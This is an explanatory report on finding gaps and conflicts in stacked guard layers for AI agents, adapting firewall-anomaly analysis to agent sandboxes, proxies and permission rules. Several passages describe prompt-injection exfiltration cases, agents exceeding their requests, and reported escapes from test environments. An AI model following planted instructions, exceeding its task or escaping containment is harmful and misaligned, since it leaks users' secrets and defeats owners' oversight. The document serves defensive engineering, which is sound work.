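# Finding gaps and conflicts in stacked guard layers for AI agents

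## What are agent guard layers, and what counts as a gap or a conflict?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns parts of that text into tool calls (such as reading a file, running a command or sending a request), carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then proposes its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. An agent with access to a shell can do roughly what its user's account can do, so the people who run one usually restrict it, and they seldom rely on a single mechanism.

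A guard layer is a mechanism with its own configuration that can allow, deny or alter an agent's actions. An agent's stack consists of its guard layers and the routes by which its actions reach them. Even when every layer follows its configuration exactly, the stack as a whole can let through something the owner forbade or block something the task needs. Network engineers had this problem with firewalls long before agents existed, and some of their methods apply to agents too, as do some from access control and formal verification.

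### One upload and the layers in its way

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studied a coding agent that must send a status report to an approved ingestion service, a server that collects such reports. In the attack version, the agent reads planted text instructing it to send a file containing a secret to the same server. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A production stack often has more layers than the one in this experiment, and they would handle the upload roughly as follows.

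The model proposes the upload as a tool call, and the harness checks the call against its permission rules before running it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the tool run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. These rules check the tool's name and arguments, which here means the name of the service and perhaps the text of the report. A model-based monitor, which is a language model or trained classifier, may then judge whether the call is acceptable. It can consider things that no fixed rule covers, such as what the user asked for, but it makes some errors.

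If the agent makes the upload through a shell command, the harness starts a new process, which the operating system can restrict. A process can do almost nothing outside its own memory without a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the operating system's core. Seccomp, a Linux feature, filters these calls. A typical filter refuses calls that mount file systems or inspect other processes. Seccomp works on the call and its raw arguments, so it cannot distinguish a status report from a password. Landlock, another Linux feature, limits the paths that a process may read or write. A simpler way to restrict file access is to mount some directories read-only. An agent drafting a report needs to write to its workspace but doesn't need to change system directories.

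The process usually runs inside a container or a virtual machine. A container gives the process its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates it from the host. People use the word "sandbox" loosely for this enclosure and the restrictions inside it. If the owner has given the sandbox no network access, the upload is blocked here. Often, though, the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks each connection's destination against a list of approved ones and may also inspect the request.

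Some stacks also use a host mediator, a component outside the sandbox that carries out approved requests for the agent. In Singh and Srinivasa's stack, the sandbox has no network route, so the mediator sends the upload from outside once the guard on tool calls approves it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the company's mediator for git, the version-control system. This mediator is a proxy that verifies a limited credential sent from inside the sandbox and checks the content of the request, for instance that a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

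The report's arrival at the server is an effect, something that an action changes or discloses in the world. The route it took is a path. A layer's enforcement point is the place on that path where the layer inspects the action and can stop it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths that an agent's actions can take, and starts from the observation that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

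In Claude Code, the built-in read tool and a shell command can both read the same file. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that a control covering one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic confirms that an entry denying reads in the sandbox settings does not affect the built-in read tool, which follows the permission rules instead.

### Why owners stack layers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) bases its case for layering largely on single defences that failed. Claude Code at first required the user's approval for every write, command and network access. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%, and later an "auto mode" in which a classifier takes over approvals. By the company's figures,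 the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than it was asked to do. That miss rate is tolerable only if another defence backs up the classifier, and Anthropic recommends using it as one layer inside a sandbox.

A defence that looks for departures from the user's intent cannot detect an attack when the malicious instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on readable files protect against such an attack.

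NVIDIA (2026) similarly called for security controls independent of the agent in September, after several laboratories reported that agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them during tests. NVIDIA sells hardware for this purpose, but the reports it cites came from the laboratories.

### OpenShell inside a virtual machine

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, combines several of these layers. NVIDIA (2026) divides it into four components. The gateway manages sandboxes and their policies. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its files and processes. The supervisor, which runs separately, checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. The policy prover uses formal verification to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the maximum the organisation has set.

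NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the fixed order in which the status report would travel through these parts. When the agent opens a connection, the sandbox intercepts it with seccomp, identifies the calling program from trusted process records and passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, adds any credentials the policy allows, opens the real connection and relays the traffic. The supervisor is therefore both network proxy and host mediator. An outer fence blocks every other way out of the sandbox. Under Docker, a common container system, the agent's container has no networking at all. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent.

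Someone reading the policy file could still misjudge what this arrangement blocks. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an approved endpoint with no protocol setting accepts any HTTP method and path. An operator can add rules for individual requests, but their default mode is "audit", in which the proxy logs a violation and forwards the traffic anyway. For example, if a rule lets the agent read from a server but not upload to it, the proxy still forwards uploads until the operator switches the mode to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode so that a wrong rule does not break the agent's work. This is sensible, but somebody has to remember to switch modes afterward.

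In July 2026 Red Hat described running OpenShell inside its OpenShift sandboxed containers, which use Kata Containers to run each pod (the Kubernetes unit for running containers) in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. OpenShell filters outgoing traffic but relies on the kernel being uncompromised. The virtual machine contains damage to the kernel but does not filter traffic, so a stolen secret could still be sent out. Red Hat tried one attack on the kernel and one attempt to send out a secret, and only the pod with both layers stopped both. It also wrote that the two layers "compose cleanly because they operate at different levels of the architecture", but two attacks are limited evidence for that claim.

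Red Hat tested an older design in which the supervisor shared a kernel with the agent, so a kernel exploit could corrupt the enforcement mechanism. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes that design, which puts a supervisor inside every sandbox. The current supervisor runs outside the sandbox. Under Docker, however, it runs in a second container, and containers on one host normally share its kernel, so Red Hat's concern probably still applies there to some extent.

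### Who sets each layer

One person seldom configures a whole stack. Claude Code reads its settings from four files, and an organisation can deliver managed settings on top of those, as Anthropic explains. Codex has separate settings for what the agent can touch and when it must ask, according to slides from UT Austin. The vendor typically supplies the model-based monitor. OpenShell's developers set its seccomp filter, which users cannot change, and the operator writes the file and network policy. A platform team commonly picks the container runtime and runs the cluster's network controls. On Kubernetes, OpenShell's outer fence works only if the cluster's networking software enforces the network policy. The mediator may be a few hundred lines of code that somebody wrote to make an integration work.

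People who write defaults for one layer also have to guess what will run above it. In March 2026, OpenShell's default policy had full support for Claude Code but none for Codex. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* warned that the proxy would deny non-Claude agents' calls to their own models until the operator supplied a suitable policy.

The layers also change at different times, so a security review of the stack may be out of date within hours. OpenShell's file and process restrictions stay fixed for the life of a sandbox, but its network policy can change while the sandbox is running. When the agent requests an unlisted endpoint, the operator can approve it on the spot, and the approval lasts until the sandbox ends. Claude Code applies an edited permission rule from the next tool call.

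Most tools for inspecting the result cover only one layer. Claude Code has a dialog that lists all its permission rules and the file each comes from, which covers the harness but not the proxy or the virtual machine. OpenShell's policy prover goes further and, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, can either show that modelled permissions stay within a boundary or identify a concrete action that exceeds it. But it works from OpenShell's policy, and the harness's rules are in other files. The owner would like to know the allow set of the whole stack, meaning every action that the combined layers let through. That set depends on all these configurations together, and usually nobody has worked it out.

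### Gaps, conflicts and intended disagreement

A gap is a forbidden effect that at least one path lets through. Anthropic had one in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine with a list of approved network destinations. The list included Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and that Claude would follow the instructions and upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company closed the gap with a second proxy that admits only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. Every layer had worked as configured,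 which is why the definition is based on the effect and doesn't require a malfunction. The secret sent to the approved ingestion service is the same kind of gap.

A conflict is a disagreement between layers that blocks a required action or stops another layer from doing its job. In Cowork, the virtual machine that contained Claude also shut out endpoint detection and response software, which many companies install to watch each computer for signs of an attack. As a result, the company's security team could not inspect a process running on its own machines. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. Conflicts that block required work are easier to notice, because the work fails. For example, if the permission rules approve the status report but the sandbox has no network access, the report never arrives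 without a mediator.

Most disagreement between layers is harmless, and much of it is deliberate. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* includes GitHub in its list of approved network destinations, but also has the harness require the user's explicit approval before the agent pushes code there. The outer layer, the network list, limits every program in the sandbox, while the stricter inner layer requires confirmation for actions that other people will see. The push can still happen once the user agrees, so the confirmation causes a brief interruption but doesn't block any required effect. If a checking tool reported every such difference as a fault, its list would be too long to be useful.

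The owner needs a written list of required and forbidden effects to tell harmful disagreement from the intended kind. Singh and Srinivasa's list for their experiment allowed public task output to go to the ingestion service, barred the secret from reaching that service or the unauthorised server they also ran, and required the protected files to stay unchanged. It also permitted reading the secret, because the agent has legitimate reasons to read its configuration. Without that last entry, a reviewer could reasonably have recorded every such read as a gap. Required effects matter just as much, because a sandbox with no network conflicts with the rest of the stack when the task is to upload a report but is a good configuration when the task is to tidy up code.

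The list is hard to write. Before the Cowork disclosure, few owners would have thought to forbid uploads to someone else's account at a destination they trusted. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable through it, so there are many more effects to consider. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

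## How do network engineers find contradictory firewall rules?

An owner who hasn't yet listed the required and forbidden effects can still check whether the rules contradict one another, since a contradiction often points to a mistake. Network engineers developed methods for this in the early 2000s, when firewall mistakes were common. *FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2006) cites a study by Wool of 37 firewalls that companies were using in 2004. All 37 had errors, and 36 had them in more than one place.

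A firewall accepts or denies packets, the small units of data that networks carry, usually by checking them against an ordered list of rules. Each rule has an action and a condition, which can cover the packet's protocol, source and destination addresses, and port numbers. In a first-match list, the firewall applies the first rule that fits the packet and ignores the rest. If no rule fits, it applies a default action, often denying the packet. Some firewalls apply the last matching rule instead, but their lists can be reordered into first-match lists.

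Yuan and colleagues show how easily such a list goes wrong with two lines, which in plain words are:

1. Accept TCP traffic to any destination if the sender's address begins with 192.168.
2. Deny TCP traffic to port 3127 if the sender's address begins with 192.168.1.

The first line covers 65,536 addresses, and the second is meant to stop 256 of them from reaching port 3127, which the MyDoom.A worm used as a backdoor. The second line never takes effect because every packet it describes has already matched the first. Each line is reasonable by itself, and whoever added the second probably believed they had closed the backdoor.

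### Anomalies within one firewall

Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, define five anomalies that can occur in a single list:

- Shadowing: an earlier rule with a different action matches every packet that a later rule matches, so the later rule never takes effect.
- Generalization: a later rule matches every packet that an earlier rule matches, and others besides, but has a different action.
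- Correlation: two rules with different actions overlap, and each also matches packets that the other does not. Their order decides what happens to the overlap.
- Redundancy: another rule already applies the same action to the same packets, so removing the redundant rule changes nothing.
- Irrelevance: no packet that the rule matches ever passes through this firewall.

Network engineers classify shadowing and redundancy as errors, and correlation and generalization as warnings. Redundancy counts as an error only because extra rules slow the firewall down, and they object to irrelevant rules for much the same reason.

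Generalization gets only a warning because administrators use it to write exceptions. Swapping the two lines above turns them into a generalization. The firewall then denies port 3127 to the 256 addresses before accepting everything else, which is what the administrator wanted. The tool should still report the pair because later deleting or moving the first rule will change what happens to those packets.

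### Anomalies between firewalls

Larger networks have several firewalls, often under different administrators. On any route, the upstream firewall is the one nearer the source of the traffic and the downstream firewall is nearer the destination. Al-Shaer and colleagues define four anomalies between them:

- Shadowing: the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream firewall accepts.
- Spuriousness: the upstream firewall permits traffic that the downstream firewall denies, so unwanted packets cross part of the network.
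- Redundancy: the downstream firewall denies traffic that the upstream firewall has already blocked.
- Correlation: a rule in each firewall overlaps the other only partly. This counts as an anomaly even when both rules have the same action. If both accept, for example, only the traffic in the overlap gets through.

They also argue that this list is complete. The conditions of any two rules stand in one of six relations: completely disjoint, partially disjoint, identical, subset, superset or correlated. Each rule either accepts or denies, so each relation has four combinations of action and position, which makes 24 cases. In eight of these, the conditions are completely or partially disjoint, so no packet matches both rules and they cannot conflict. In another, both firewalls accept identical traffic, which is how permitted traffic gets through. The other 15 are anomalies: four cases of shadowing,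 five of spuriousness, two of redundancy and four of correlation.

The argument is sound as a count of cases if each firewall denies by default and has no shadowing or redundancy of its own. It compares only two rules at a time. Many of the 15 cases are harmless in practice, including the one where both firewalls deny the same traffic.

Al-Shaer and colleagues had 12 network administrators write rules that followed a stated security policy, first for a single firewall (40 rules on average) and then for a network of three (90 rules). For experts, the number of anomalies was about 8% of the number of rules with one firewall and 18% with three. For beginners, the figures were 27% and 39%. These percentages overstate how many dangerous mistakes people made, because redundant and spurious rules were common at every level of experience. Still, even experts did worse with three firewalls than with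 one, which is discouraging for anyone who runs a stack of very different layers.

*Classification and Analysis of Communication Protection Policy Anomalies* (Valenza, Basile and colleagues, 2017) reports that some Cisco routers include this method of detecting packet-filter anomalies. It calls this the only notable exception to industry's neglect of such methods.

### Several rules that hide another

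Comparing rules two at a time misses some errors. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which rule 1 denies TCP traffic from the lower half of a block of 256 addresses, rule 3 denies it from the upper half, and rule 5 accepts it from the whole block. Rule 5 can never take effect because rules 1 and 3 together already deny all of that traffic. Neither rule covers the whole block alone, so a pairwise tool finds two generalizations, which look like ordinary exceptions, and issues two warnings instead of an error.

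A combination of earlier rules can also cover a deny rule, which is more dangerous. *Analysis of Policy Anomalies on Distributed Network Security Setups* (Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia, 2006) describes a list that accepts sources 10 to 50, then accepts sources 40 to 90, then denies sources 30 to 80. The two accept rules together cover everything the deny rule was meant to stop. A tool that compares rules in pairs reports only correlation.

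Al-Shaer and colleagues do split rules whose ranges partly overlap before comparing them. This could expose the second case, because each piece of the deny rule would then sit inside a single accept rule. However, Alfaro and colleagues point out that the work gives no specific algorithm for splitting. Splitting would not help with the first case, because the two halves sit entirely inside the whole block and there is no partial overlap to split.

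### How FIREMAN reads a list

FIREMAN, the tool that Yuan and colleagues built, compares each rule with the combined effect of all the rules before it. As it goes down the list it keeps track of four sets of packets:

- A, the packets accepted so far
- D, the packets denied so far
- F, the packets diverted to another list (needed only for firewalls such as Linux Netfilter, where a rule can jump to a different list)
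- R, the packets that remain

If I is the set of all packets that can arrive at the list, then

R = I ∩ ¬(A ∪ D ∪ F)

At the top of the list, A, D and F are empty, and R equals I. Suppose the next rule accepts packets that meet condition P. If P lies entirely within R, no earlier rule has handled these packets, and FIREMAN reports no problem. If P and R have nothing in common, the rule can never take effect, and FIREMAN compares P with D to identify the cause. If all of P is in D, earlier rules have denied every packet the rule should accept, so the rule is shadowed. If none of P is in D, the rule is redundant. If only part of P is in D, the rule is redundant and also correlated with an earlier rule.

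If only part of P remains, FIREMAN may warn of correlation or generalization, or find that the new rule makes an earlier one redundant. It then adds R ∩ P to A and goes to the next rule. Deny rules work the same way with A and D swapped.

In the address block example, rule 1 puts the lower half into D and rule 3 adds the upper half. When FIREMAN reaches rule 5, all of that rule's packets are already in D and none are in R, so it reports shadowing.

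These sets are far too large to list. Two addresses, two ports and a protocol number take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. FIREMAN stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one bit at a time and ends in yes or no. The diagram merges repeated parts and leaves out bits that don't affect the result. For instance, the address block 128.0.0.0/8 begins with the bits 10000000 and 192.0.0.0/8 begins with 11000000, so the diagram for both blocks skips the second bit. For a fixed order of bits, two equal sets always have the same diagram, so FIREMAN can compare sets quickly. It checked a list of 800 rules in under three seconds.

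*Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012) criticizes FIREMAN for examining each rule only against those before it and for failing to identify exactly which rules are involved in an anomaly. The paper's own tool divides all packets into segments, grouping those that match exactly the same rules, so an administrator can see which rules apply to each segment. On real policies, mostly from campus networks, this method found 6.5% of rules to be redundant on average, compared with 3.8% for pairwise comparison.

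### Several firewalls and several routes

For a network, FIREMAN also needs a map of which firewalls traffic can pass through. Firewalls in series stand one after another on the same route, and a packet must get past all of them. Firewalls in parallel stand on alternative routes, and a packet needs to get past only one. This gives simple equations for what the combination accepts and denies:

| | Accepted | Denied |
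|---|---|---|
| In series | intersection of the accepted sets | union of the denied sets |
| In parallel | union of the accepted sets | intersection of the denied sets |

The example network of Yuan and colleagues has two outer firewalls, W and X, each on its own internet connection. Behind them is a zone for public servers, and behind that are two inner firewalls, Y and Z, which protect the internal network. Treating each firewall as a single filter, the traffic that can get from the internet to the internal network is

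A = (A_W ∪ A_X) ∩ (A_Y ∪ A_Z)

Firewalls W and Z both deny a certain kind of traffic to an internal address range, so the route through W and Y blocks it, as does the route through X and Z. But the traffic can still get in through X and then Y. Yuan and colleagues call this a cross-path inconsistency, meaning that one path denies packets that another path to the same destination accepts.

FIREMAN looks for contradictions between paths by computing which traffic each path lets through to the protected network and checking that the sets are equal. It assumes that traffic may take any physically possible path, whatever the current routing tables contain, because routes change when links fail and an attacker may be able to inject false routing messages. Checking every path separately could take a very long time, so FIREMAN merges paths where they meet and reuses earlier results. Even so, it took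 up to 20 minutes to check a random network of 20 firewalls with five connections each.

The last step compares the delivered traffic with the administrator's blacklist of forbidden traffic and whitelist of traffic the network needs. It finds an error if the firewalls let through anything on the blacklist or block anything on the whitelist.

### What FIREMAN found in three real configurations

Companies rarely share their firewall rules, and Yuan and colleagues obtained only three configurations:

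| Configuration | Rules | Policy violations | Inconsistencies | Inefficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco PIX, company network | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| OpenBSD packet filter, campus network | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco PIX, another company | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All 16 inconsistencies were warnings from one list of 141 rules in the first configuration. The list accepted diagnostic messages to four machines, denied two kinds of these messages to the surrounding networks, and accepted the rest. Yuan and colleagues think the list was probably correct. If so, 16 of the tool's 31 findings were not configuration mistakes.

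The campus firewall violated its administrator's own policy. The administrator had left a comment in the file about wanting to deny all unroutable packets, which have addresses that should never appear on the public internet, but broad rules for name lookups and clock synchronisation accepted packets from unallocated address blocks. The rules didn't contradict each other, so only a blacklist could expose the problem. None of the three firewalls had special protection against outside access.

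FIREMAN's default blacklist came from published guidelines and lists of common errors, so some of these violations may have been choices the owners were happy with. The tool had no default whitelist, so it didn't check whether the firewalls blocked anything their owners needed.

Yuan and colleagues prove that FIREMAN finds every misconfiguration and reports no false ones. It can do this because a firewall has finitely many states, which lets the tool in effect test every packet on every path. But as they acknowledge, the proof applies only to misconfigurations as they classify them, and some of these are warnings that an administrator may rightly ignore. Their classification doesn't cover a rule that accepts traffic to the wrong server, if the rule contradicts nothing and the server is not on the blacklist.

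### Adding intrusion detectors

Alfaro and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to networks that combine firewalls with intrusion detection systems, which raise alerts about traffic but do not block it. They made the two types of rules comparable by treating "deny" and "alert" as one kind of decision, and "accept" and "pass without alert" as the other.

They name three anomalies between a firewall and a component downstream of it, which may be another firewall or a detector. In shadowing, the downstream component neither blocks nor reports traffic that the firewall blocks. In redundancy, it blocks or reports traffic that the firewall has already blocked. In misconnection, the firewall permits traffic that the downstream component blocks or reports. They also extend the term "irrelevance" to cover alerts about attacks that cannot harm the destination, such as a WinNuke attack on a network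 of Unix machines that are not vulnerable to it.

The term "misconnection" doesn't suit detectors well. A detector behind a firewall receives only the traffic that the firewall lets through, so any alert rule that can fire will count as a misconnection, and the rest will count as redundant. The reported misconnections are still useful as a list of suspicious traffic that nothing upstream blocks, but most will need no repair.

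Intrusion detectors also examine fields that firewalls ignore, such as packet length. *Distributed Firewalls and IDS Interoperability Checking Based on a Formal Approach* (Karoui, Ben Ftima and Ben Ghezala, 2013) gives both kinds of rule the same fields and enters "All" wherever a rule has no value. This works when the layers differ by a field or two, but it is much harder when one layer checks a shell command and another checks a network connection.

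### The same anomalies in an agent stack

None of these papers is about AI agents, but most of their ideas carry over if layers replace firewalls and actions replace packets. For a shell command, the harness's permission rules are upstream, and the sandbox and proxy are downstream. An action must get past every layer on its path, so the path's allow set is the intersection of the layers' allow sets. The stack's allow set is the union over all its paths. For an upload that could go either through a proxy or through a host mediator, this would be

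stack = (harness ∩ sandbox ∩ proxy) ∪ (harness ∩ mediator)

There is a gap if this union contains an action with a forbidden effect, and a conflict if it contains no action that achieves a required effect. Layers that only raise alerts and rules in OpenShell's audit mode remove nothing from the union.

Alternative paths matter more for an AI agent than for a network packet, which does not choose its route, because an agent that fails on one path may try another.

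The anomalies translate roughly as follows. The ratings are for an agent's owner and differ in places from those for firewalls.

| Anomaly | Example in an agent stack | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing in one layer | An early rule allows all requests to a server, and a later one denies uploads to it | Error |
| Generalization in one layer | A rule denies reading a credentials file, and a later one allows reading the whole workspace | Warning, usually intended |
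| Correlation in one layer | One rule allows a program to reach any server, and another denies all programs access to one server | Warning |
| Redundancy in one layer | Two rules allow the same command | Warning |
| Irrelevance | A deny rule covers actions that never pass through its layer | Error if the owner relies on it |
| Shadowing between layers | The harness denies a push that the proxy would accept | Error only if the task needs the push |
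| Spuriousness between layers | The harness allows an upload that the proxy denies | Error only if the task needs the upload |
| Redundancy between layers | The harness and the sandbox both deny reading a credentials file | Usually wanted |
| Correlation between layers | The harness allows one program to reach any server, and the proxy allows any program to reach one server | Warning, usually intended |
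| Cross-path inconsistency | A shell command cannot read a file that the built-in read tool can | Error if the owner forbade the effect |

The first row depends on how the layer orders its rules. If deny rules always win, a broad allow rule cannot hide a deny rule, but a broad deny rule can still hide an allow rule that the task needs.

Redundancy within a layer becomes a warning instead of an error because a few extra rules hardly slow an agent down. But an owner who deletes one of two identical allow rules may think they have withdrawn the permission when the other rule still grants it.

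An irrelevant rule is more serious in an agent stack than in a firewall, where it mostly wastes time. In an agent stack, an irrelevant deny rule can leave the owner believing in a protection that doesn't exist. For example, Claude Code's sandbox entry that denies reads is irrelevant to the built-in read tool, so an owner who wrote only that entry would have a gap.

Shadowing between layers is less serious for agents than for firewalls. Yuan and colleagues class a downstream accept rule as an error if the upstream firewalls block all its traffic, since the administrator who wrote the rule must have wanted that traffic. That inference is weaker for agents, because a proxy's list of approved servers may cover many programs, and the harness may be stricter for good reason, as with Apache Magpie's approval rule for pushes.

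FIREMAN's test for cross-path inconsistency is also too strict, because it requires all paths to deliver the same traffic. A stack with a host mediator breaks that requirement on purpose. A checker for agents should list the differences between paths, but report an error only when a difference leads to a forbidden effect.

Some faults will escape any such check. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) attributes the success of decision diagrams on firewalls to the finite range of addresses and ports. Shell commands and the judgements of a model-based monitor aren't bounded in this way. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which deals with rules for agents' tool calls, acknowledges that static analysis can find conflicts and dead rules but can't determine whether a valid policy captures what the organisation intended.

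Duplicate denials need the most care, because the firewall literature often treats them as unnecessary. The rule editor of Al-Shaer and colleagues puts a new deny rule only in the firewall nearest the source. *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia, 2008) describes a later tool that merges several firewalls' rules into one policy and stops with an error when it finds a duplicate. In an agent stack, the layer nearest the source is the harness, and its rules may cover only some of the ways the agent can act.

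A second denial is useful if the first layer fails or somebody changes its configuration. Yuan and colleagues note that administrators often consider such duplicates good practice for this reason. The second denial may also cover actions that never reach the first layer. Alfaro and colleagues describe an outer firewall that blocks web traffic to an internal network and an inner firewall with a rule that seems to repeat the block. The inner rule also blocks web traffic from the public servers between the two firewalls, which never passes through the outer one, so deleting the rule would let that traffic into the internal network. A deny rule in a sandbox can be useful in the same way if a program reaches a file without going through the harness's read tool.

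Duplicates can also reveal faults while the agent is running. If two rules are redundant, the first should block everything the second would. If the second ever blocks something, Alfaro and colleagues conclude that at least one of the components is not working properly. An owner could mark the duplicates they want to keep, so the checker stops reporting them, and set an alarm for whenever the second rule in a pair blocks something.

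## What happens when several rules or layers judge the same action?

The firewalls that FIREMAN analyses apply the first rule that matches a packet. Most mechanisms in an agent's stack don't work this way, and they also differ from each other. For example, Claude Code and Docker's agent software both use the words "allow", "ask" and "deny", but they combine the rules differently. Suppose an owner allows all git commands but wants to confirm every push. Claude Code would prompt the user before a push. With the same two rules in its configuration file, Docker's agent software would push without asking, because a matching allow rule takes priority over an ask rule, according to Docker's *Permissions*. Anyone working out a stack's allow set first has to find out how each layer combines its rules.

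### How deployed mechanisms combine rules

A process can have several seccomp filters at once, for example one from the container runtime and one that a program inside the container adds for itself. For each system call, as Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* explains, the kernel runs every filter, and each filter returns an action. The kernel carries out the action with the highest precedence. From highest to lowest, the actions are:

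1. kill the process
2. kill the thread
3. send the thread a signal instead of running the call
4. return an error
5. refer the call to a supervising process
6. notify a tracing program
7. log the call and run it
8. run the call

One refusal is therefore enough to stop a call, whatever the order of the filters. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in place when a process starts a new program. If one filter refers a call to a supervisor and another returns an error, the kernel returns the error without notifying the supervisor. An owner who relies on the supervisor's log won't see that the agent attempted the call.

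A program using Landlock first declares which access rights its ruleset handles, such as writing to files or opening TCP connections. It then adds rules that grant those rights for particular directories or ports. If several rules cover the same file, the program gets all the rights they grant. The kernel refuses a handled right that no rule grants, but the ruleset doesn't restrict rights it doesn't handle. For example, a ruleset that handles only writing, and grants it in one directory, doesn't restrict reading anywhere. The exception is moving or linking a file into a different directory, which Landlock refuses by default even if the ruleset doesn't handle it. Each further ruleset that a process applies to itself adds a layer, and the kernel permits an action only if every layer allows it.

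Standard Kubernetes network policies contain no deny rules. Each policy selects some pods and lists connections they may make or accept. If several policies select the same pod, their allowances add up and their order doesn't matter. A pod that no policy selects can connect to anything. Once a policy selects a pod for outgoing traffic, Kubernetes blocks all outgoing traffic from that pod that no policy lists, and incoming traffic works the same way. A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends.

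OpenShell's policy file has separate blocks for files and for the network. The agent can access only the file paths listed in the file block. Each entry in the network block pairs programs with servers, and a program can reach the servers in every entry that names it. In an example from NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the program that runs JavaScript can reach both GitHub and a package registry because it appears in an entry for each. The GitHub entry allows only reading, while the registry entry doesn't inspect requests. The reference has no rule for two entries that name the same program and server but set different limits, so an operator would be wise to avoid such a pair or test what it does.

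Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules. Anthropic says a more specific rule gets no priority, so if one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud and another allows the command that lists stored files, Claude Code blocks the listing. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other. When the agent chains several commands, every part needs permission, and a deny rule that matches one part blocks the whole chain.

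If no rule matches, the result depends on the permission mode. Manual mode asks the user about most actions but runs commands recognised as read-only without asking. Auto mode passes actions to the classifier. The "dontAsk" mode denies any action that would otherwise cause a prompt, and "bypassPermissions" approves nearly everything.

In some products, specific rules take priority over general ones. The coding agent Devin has a list of commands that may run outside its sandbox. According to Devin's documentation, the most specific matching rule within one settings source decides. An administrator can therefore forbid all commands from running outside the sandbox and make an exception for one program. Claude Code's permission rules for commands don't allow such an exception to a general ban. If the user's and the team's Devin settings disagree, the stricter one applies.

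| Mechanism | How it combines rules | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | The action with the highest precedence wins | Every filter must return an action, so its author chooses the default |
| Landlock | Grants within a ruleset add up, and all rulesets must permit the action | Refuses rights that the ruleset handles and permits the others |
| Kubernetes network policies | Allowances add up | Permits everything if no policy selects the pod, otherwise refuses |
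| OpenShell network entries | Allowances add up | Refuses |
| Claude Code permission rules | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | The permission mode decides |
| Docker's agent permissions | Deny beats allow, and allow beats ask | The safety mode decides |
| Devin's sandbox exclusions | The most specific rule wins within a source, the strictest verdict across sources | Keeps the command in the sandbox |

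Order can still matter in Claude Code. Developers who build agents on it can supply their own permission check, which is the last of six steps. An allow rule applies at the fifth, so the calls it approves never reach the developer's check. This is the same fault as shadowing in a firewall. Anthropic's TypeScript SDK warns about some cases of it, but the warning doesn't account for allow rules in settings files.

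### Four verdicts and three ways to combine them

Research on access control has a general vocabulary for these differences. Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016), in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, separate the component that evaluates the policies from the component that enforces the result. The first can return four verdicts:

- Permit
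- Deny
- Not applicable: no policy covers the request.
- Indeterminate: an error occurred during the evaluation.

The policy language FACPL resembles XACML, a widely used industry standard, but unlike XACML it has a precise mathematical definition. A combining algorithm turns the verdicts of several policies into one. The usual ones are deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable.

Two rules apply to the agent that sends reports to an approved ingestion service. The first permits requests to that service, and the second denies requests that contain a secret. If planted text leads the agent to send a secret there, the first rule returns "permit" and the second returns "deny". Deny-overrides blocks the upload, and permit-overrides lets it through. First-applicable also lets it through because the permit rule comes first, but would block it if the owner had reversed the order.

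For an ordinary report, the second rule does not apply, so all three algorithms return "permit". If the program that looks for secrets crashes, the second rule returns "indeterminate". Deny-overrides then also returns "indeterminate", because the rule might have denied the upload if the program had worked. Permit-overrides ignores the failure and returns "permit".

| First rule | Second rule | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
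|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| Permit | Not applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

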